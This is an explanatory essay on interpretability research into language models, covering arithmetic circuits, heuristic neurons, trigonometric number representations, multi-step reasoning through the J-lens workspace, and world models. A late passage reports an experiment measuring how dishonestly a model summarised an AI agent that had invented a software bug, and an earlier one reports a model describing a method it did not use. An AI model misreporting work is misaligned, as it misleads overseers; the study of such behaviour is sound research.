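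Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorised sums or relies on precise machinery for exact calculation that few other texts use. Both would have low average curvature. So the method separates what many texts use from what few use, which is close to separating general processing from lookup, but not the same. The researchers also warn that further training might bring back the memorised text.

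If the whole model were a lookup, this edit should have damaged logical reasoning as well as the recall of quotations. The lookup version is much stronger when it is limited to reciting passages and recalling facts that the prompt doesn't supply. In that case, neither a confident answer to an obscure factual question nor a failure on one is good evidence about whether a model can reason. The heuristics version is compatible with nearly everything here except the induction head, which does the same thing whatever the tokens are. Even the survival of logical reasoning doesn't count against it, because a rule of thumb used in millions of texts would also have high curvature and would have survived the edit.

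## How does a language model add two numbers?

Merullo and colleagues found that their edit damaged arithmetic far more than logic, but they could not tell whether it had removed memorised sums or precise machinery for calculating. Addition is a good test case because a table, a set of rules of thumb and an algorithm would look quite different inside a model. A table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 has 10,000 entries and does not cover 100 + 7. The column method taught in schools needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A rule of thumb only narrows down the answer. For example, two odd numbers have an even sum, and a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98.

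### The circuit for 36 + 59

The most detailed account is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph for its answer, 95. To see what each feature in the graph responded to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

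Information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92". A second path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues call the features for such pairs lookup table features. They also found a third path of intermediate precision.

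The last layers combine the results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate is 3 too low, but any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would lead to the same answer. No step in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

The table step is there because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and activates if the total is high enough. Write u(a) for the contribution of the first number and v(b) for that of the second, and set the threshold at zero. Then

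[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If the feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature also activates for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

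Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the estimate of the size barely changed, but the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. The interventions are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that each feature's label is exactly right. The team got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

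### The model's own account of its method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in school. But the researchers' attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation showed the same estimate and the same table entry as before.

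Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in training forced the two to agree. So we can't find out whether a model uses an algorithm by asking it, even when its answer and the method it describes are both correct. That might change if the model wrote out the columns before answering, because later steps could then use the digits it had written.

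### One table entry, many uses

Lindsey and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the 6-and-9 feature was active, and many didn't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The current one had started at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. Another was a business plan in which a cost rose from $26,880 to $35,820.

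The feature was also active in academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for this citation contained five features from the simple addition problems, and features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Because the citation is real, the model might have memorised it instead. To test this, the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit came from the addition table rather than from a year stored with the citation.

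A table entry can also supply an intermediate result. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards saying "9", but they also feed into features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the second use when there is more to calculate. Lindsey and colleagues call this graph suggestive of a general strategy, and that caution is appropriate because the evidence comes from one expression.

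### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favorable conclusion after studying the neurons of four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" for each of the four basic operations and kept only those the model got right. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for each operation.

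Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. In 226 − 68, for example, one pattern is that the first number is even, and another is that the result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron either slightly boosts certain answers or passes information to later neurons, and the boosts add up in favour of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

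The components they identified account for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, which shows where the arithmetic happens but not how. Two findings support the heuristics themselves. An automatic procedure could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic, and removing the neurons of one type did the most damage to the problems that type applied to. Accuracy on those problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and didn't fall further partly because several other heuristics covered the same problem.

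More heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker, so a lack of applicable rules does not explain the errors. A model that works like this has no step that checks whether the answer is exact.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the types themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people wouldn't think of. The models they studied also read a number like 226 as one token, whereas column addition needs separate digits. Models that read numbers digit by digit might add differently.

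Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model's rules of thumb for arithmetic depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama-3 models problems in symbols, in Python code and in words. The most important neurons were largely the same in all three formats, even though accuracy varied. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 97% of the multiplication problems right as code but only 65% as word problems. The researchers took additions and subtractions that Llama-3-8B had failed in symbols but solved in another format, and copied the important neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

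The repair shows that the same neurons deliver the answer in each format, though it is less impressive because the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already found the answer. Individual neurons responded to somewhat different patterns in different formats, and for addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three. The model is still using rules of thumb, but they are about numbers rather than a particular kind of text.

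### Addition as rotation

Transformers can also learn a general method. The clearest example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who trained a tiny one-layer network only to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock, so 80 + 50 gives 17. The researchers worked out the network's whole algorithm.

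The algorithm turns numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 480 degrees, or 120 after taking off a full turn, which is 4 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

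For 9 and 7, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer has a difference of zero and scores 1. But a single clock with 113 positions is hard to read, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart and score almost the same. The network therefore uses five clocks that run at different speeds. Ignoring the weight that it gives to each clock, the score is

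score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 80 + 50, all five cosines equal 1 when c is 17, so they total 5. When c is 18, their values differ and total about −2. A weighted version of this formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

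The network memorised answers before it relied on this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 more passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. The change inside the network was more gradual. The rotation method grew stronger while the memorised answers were still there, and accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed those answers. So a network can contain both a lookup table and an algorithm, and its success on sums it has seen doesn't show which one is responsible.

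Other small networks learn a different procedure for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes the "Pizza" algorithm, in which the network averages the two points on the circle and computes the answer from the average's position inside the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 9 that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

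Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock method in models trained on general text. They tested GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents numbers as a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

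The circles give another way to add 36 and 59. On the circle of 100, the numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away, so a small error would give the wrong answer. On the circle of 10, the numbers are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540 degrees. That is one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. The last digit is easier to read on this circle because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart.

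Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's representation of a number with their helix and kept about 86% of its effect on the score of the correct answer. Similar formulas for individual neurons performed about 75% as well as the neurons themselves. They could see which layers turned the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but they could not isolate the calculation itself, so it remains a conjecture that these models use trigonometric identities. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, which was much better at adding than the other two models.

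### How far the accounts agree

Ameisen and colleagues think their findings broadly match both the bag of heuristics and the clock. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. The path that estimates the size of 36 + 59 resembles a slow clock, and the path for the last digit a fast one. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a similar result from an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, in which a version of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned for arithmetic used slow waves for the size of the answer and fast waves for remainders. The match is imperfect because Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that start with certain digits, which don't correspond to waves.

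However, waves alone are poor evidence of a clock. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a probe could usually read a number's last digit from the transformer's representations and could not do so at all from the LSTM's. This weakens any argument based only on finding waves, though Nanda and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark also intervened on their models.

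Fu and colleagues also found that the method depends on how numbers are split into tokens. They trained small transformers only on addition, with every number up to 999 as a single token. When the sums had up to nine digits, the models had to add in blocks of three digits, and they reliably learned to represent remainders. Models trained on sums that fitted into one token did not learn this reliably. Of two such runs that differed only in their random starting point, one grokked and the other never generalised.

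Longer sums also involve a split between exact and approximate parts. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it has worked through the columns that produce it. According to Wen and colleagues, it combines the sum of the current column with a continuous estimate of the carry. If the next two columns to the right add to 14 and 11, the estimate is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which the model rounds down to a carry of 1. An estimate of 1.98 should also give 1, but a little noise can push it over 2 and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors cluster near these whole-number thresholds. Most of the evidence comes from probes and maps of the last layer, so it is weaker than evidence from interventions, but the proposed mechanism explains why the model so often misses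 by exactly one.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. All of these studies used models that are small or old by current standards and had them answer without writing out intermediate steps.

### Heuristic or algorithm?

Whether the method in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an algorithm depends on what we require of one. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual definition, a finite set of rules for turning inputs into outputs. A bag of heuristics would meet that definition. They also expect an algorithm to consist of modular subroutines that a system can reuse and recombine, which is a stricter requirement. The 6-and-9 entry meets it too, because the model uses the entry for bare sums, publication years and the times of observations. A child who adds in columns has also memorised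 this entry, so memorisation doesn't disqualify it.

The school method is guaranteed to give the right answer for numbers of any length, provided that each step is right. This circuit combines a table entry with an estimate, so its answer is right only if the estimate is close enough. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. I would call the circuit's method an algorithm with an approximate step, although "heuristic" is a reasonable name for the estimate.

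 Nothing about the two-digit circuit shows how it would cope with longer numbers.

The strict lookup version of the claim fails for addition because the researchers found small reusable tables and numerical patterns, not the thousands of stored sums it predicts. The heuristics version fits the findings much better, but only if a rule of thumb can be as general as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and can work in any kind of text. A model may also use both heuristics and exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics best described how models compare quantities, but noted that the same model could also contain exact computation.

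## Does a model work through intermediate steps, or jump from prompt to answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It would give the same output whether it worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or jumped straight to the answer because many texts mention Dallas, Austin and capitals together.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph for this prompt. On one route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together these activate features for saying "Austin". The other route leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

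Because attribution graphs can mislead, the researchers also tested the Texas step on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the active California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

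Replacements that were not US states also changed the answer, but the researchers had to turn the new features up further. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states, so the step is reusable but perhaps not fully general.

Each step in this chain may still be the retrieval of a stored fact. But a plain table of questions and answers cannot use one answer to look up the next, and looking up facts in steps saves much storage. Suppose a system has to answer ten kinds of question about the states that contain 1,000 cities. A table of finished answers needs 10,000 entries. A system that finds the state first needs 1,000 entries matching cities to states and 500 entries for ten facts about each of the fifty states. It can also answer questions that combine facts no training text has put together.

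### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it writes the line that will end with one. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to write most of the line before selecting a word that rhymed.

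The researchers suppressed the features for both words and turned on one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed the relevant features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

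A word that a model has planned for the end of a line can also influence the words before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer Anthropic model. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "fight" with one of "light", it wrote "Prepared to face the morning light". The replacement also changed "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned ending to choose an earlier word, while still predicting one token at a time.

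### Reading words that a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" at the start of the line using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which can detect words even when the model is not about to write them. It measures which words a small change in the residual stream would make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

Write h_ℓ,t for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A tiny change to it affects the stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for every pair of input and output numbers. The researchers averaged such tables over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

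J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages and all positions with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here W is the fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens.

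The averaging separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. In a question about legs, a stronger representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely, while in a question about webs it might favour "silk". These effects mostly disappear when averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, but the representation still makes the model more likely to say "spider".

The choice of lens affects whether intermediate steps show up. Researchers train the tuned lens, an older method, to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the J-lens on a prompt with the answer "red" and the hidden step "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, but the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had jumped to the answer.

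In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda explains how the J-lens differs from a map fitted to the output. The fitted map picks up whatever usually follows from an internal state, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed. The J-lens uses a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that later processing, so it comes closer to reading what the state already contains.

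Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. J-lens readings become meaningful about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they turn into predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes.

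### Changing an unspoken step

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the residual stream pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

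They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind each time. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some trials may have failed because the J-lens direction for a word did not quite match the model's representation of the concept.

The successful swaps might have inserted the answer directly, if the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. If the spider swap worked only by inserting an answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers.

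Arithmetic is an even clearer test. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The researchers then replaced individual intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5 with 63. When they replaced 42, the model favoured 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21, it favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so later layers must have been calculating with it.

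The model also had an internal representation of "doubled". Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But changing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

These intermediate steps also seem to represent one concept rather than a blend. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, they usually stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This differs from a single soft lookup, which blends its best matches.

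### Does the J-space carry the steps?

The J-lens might be just one of many ways to find a direction that represents a spider. To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of the variation, and a part outside it. The table shows the results of swapping each part on 90 two-step questions.

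| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space had most of the effect on the answer. The rest affected the answer mainly because later layers used it to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the rest had very little effect.

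Evidence that many different processes use the same representation is weaker. If a model had a separate rule for each kind of question, changing its representation of France might affect its answers about capitals but not those about languages. In one example, replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if all three used the same representation. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total number of successes to 101.

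Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that the J-lens misses. The swaps of 21 and 42 show that at least some numbers pass through the J-space. There is good evidence that the model puts a single representation of a country to many uses, but the results for animals and numbers are also compatible with narrower mechanisms.

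### Routine and flexible uses of the same information

The J-space matters for some tasks but not for others, even when the tasks depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one throughout the question. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

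However, when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar for eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during all of these tasks, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it.

An experiment on line breaks gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When asked for the line length of one passage, Sonnet 4.5 said 46 characters. After a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties, it said 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the number's name. But the swap did not change where the model broke the line when it was just continuing the text. No numbers appeared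 in the J-lens during that task, so the model must track the length in another form.

These experiments make it hard to say that a model either reasons or uses narrow rules. The same model can track a line's length with a mechanism for one routine job, breaking lines, which fits the heuristics version of the claim well. It can also use that length when answering a question it has rarely or never seen. The first-letter question needs something more flexible than the line-break mechanism, because the model has to pass the result of one operation to another that the prompt specifies.

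A further experiment compared following an association with acting against it. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, without naming France. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the first part of the workspace layers left the model's ability to name France almost unchanged. But when the task was to name a different country, the model answered "France" about five times as often as before. The test covered 63 items, not all of them about countries. The model apparently needs this early representation to override the obvious association, but not to follow it.

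### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's contents more broadly, taking out the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They spared the ten tokens most likely to come next, in order to disrupt the model's internal steps rather than its ability to say the answer. When they used the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

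Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The model stayed fluent, but where a prediction depended on something the context only implied, it often produced a generic continuation instead. In one passage, the original prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the altered model's prediction no longer reflected it. Without its J-space, Sonnet 4.5 behaves more like the popular picture of a language model, producing plausible text that fits the subject only loosely.

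The researchers tested the altered model on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Scores stayed close to normal | Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a supplied passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
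| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Translating, summarising and writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow tasks and those that require the model to infer something and generate text from it. But in every task on the left, the model also chooses between options or finds the answer in the prompt, while most of those on the right require it to produce its own words. J-lens directions are defined as those that make a model more likely to output particular words, so removing them might make it harder to prepare a long answer, even though the researchers kept the directions for the most likely next tokens. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence for the division because they changed one piece of information and left the rest of the J-space alone.

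The claim that automatic tasks can do without the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

In another experiment, they changed the J-space's contents by training. They took transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, interrupted them with a question asking for reflection, and trained the model to answer with statements of ethical principle. They then tested it, without the interruption, on summarising the progress of an AI agent that had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training had not included honest summaries. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the J-space,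 and when the researchers removed the directions for these words and related directions, the score rose to 0.22. So training the model's answers to one kind of question had changed its behaviour on a different task, apparently through concepts the two shared. Nanda admired the experiment but thought several other theories of how models work could have motivated it equally well.

### What outside researchers made of it

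Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, and Nanda's team tried to replicate it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, and finds the evidence compelling that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory. There is also a theoretical reason to expect one, since a calculation with several steps has to pass results from one layer to the next through the residual stream, which is the bottleneck between them.

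However, the replication was least successful on the experiments most relevant to this question. Tests involving several languages and spelling errors worked, but those involving poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda says this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

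That result could also be explained without a sequence of steps. For example, when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might represent Paris roughly as a general "Frenchness" plus something that marks capital cities. It could then detect both properties at the same time and add them, without first identifying France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer. For Qwen, Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs of properties that could be added in this way. The evidence for step-by-step factual recall is therefore good for Anthropic's models, but this replication does not extend it to Qwen.

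Nanda's team also noticed that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. Gurnee and colleagues had not reported this. One such sentence was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", which Qwen normally recognised as a pun. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss the joke and praise the egg's nutritional value. The result is preliminary, and steering can simply disrupt a model. If it holds up, some intermediate representations are about what the model should work out next, as well as facts it has already retrieved.

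The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, were more enthusiastic. They believe tools like the J-lens can now resolve the dispute over whether language models are superficial "parrots", because researchers no longer have to rely on behaviour. They also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people or animals learn to link two events separated by a short gap. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, then suggested a version for language models. The first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space's contents impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

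Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, agree that the findings are strong evidence against the view that models only reproduce learned associations. But they distinguish between a set of representations that each have some flexible uses and a unified system through which they all pass. Some representations might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little interaction between them. The J-lens might group them together only because they all make the model more likely to say particular words. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a unified system but are not convinced that one exists.

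The heuristics version of the claim, that a model is a collection of narrow rules, would be hard to reconcile with a unified system that could pass any intermediate result to any operation. It would fit more easily with a loose set of reusable representations, provided that the rules could be connected in sequence. The strong results for countries and the failures for small numbers fit this looser picture at least as well as the unified one.

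### How much can a model work out before it writes?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it produces a token. In the (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 example, Opus 4.5 reached 21 about 71% of the way through its layers and 42 about 8% later, and 49 ranked first only in the final few layers. To continue a longer calculation, a model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next token.

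Nanda notes that the leading newer models can do two- or three-step arithmetic in a single pass through the layers, without writing anything down, and expects larger models to do more. The newer models can also calculate while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Across many such trials with the Claude 4.5 models, the content the model was supposed to hold in mind tended to appear more often in the larger models.

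This capacity is limited. When the model only had to solve an arithmetic problem during the copying, the correct result appeared near the top of the J-lens list in 95% of trials. That fell to 72% when it also had to think about a topic such as citrus fruit. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the words displaced one another, so that only about six were in the J-space at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer.

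Writing out the steps makes a model less dependent on its J-space. With its J-space contents removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. So failing a long problem that must be answered at once is weak evidence that a model lacks a procedure for solving it. The model may be able to carry out every step but have too few layers to do them all in one pass.

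## Does a model represent the world behind the text, or only local rules of thumb?

A model can pass "Texas" or 21 from one layer to the next without representing anything as structured as a city or a game in progress. Many researchers think language models also represent such things. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world behind it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts this view with that of researchers who attribute language models' successes to approximate retrieval from memory.

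People use the term "world model" for different things. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A lookup table contains answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system also shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows how the planets will line up at a later date. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

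### What would count as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. Write w for the state of the room, α(w) for the camera image, f(α(w)) for the activations that the image produces, and φ(w) for the true position on the plan. There must then be a simple function g such that

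g(f(α(w))) = φ(w), at least approximately.

In practice, g is usually a linear probe. A very complex g might compute the answer itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network.

Three more conditions rule out trivial cases. If an equally simple function could read the position directly from the camera image, the network didn't have to learn it. If such a function could read the position from the motor commands, the task itself made the network represent it. If changing the internal position doesn't change the robot's movements to match, the network may contain the map without using it.

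Good performance is not part of this definition, and it is not enough to meet it. Li and colleagues would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position from a stored table of move sequences. They also don't require a network to simulate the results of actions, so their definition is closer to Andreas's map than to his simulator.

### The Othello board

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" therefore doesn't show what the board looks like unless the reader works out which discs have flipped.

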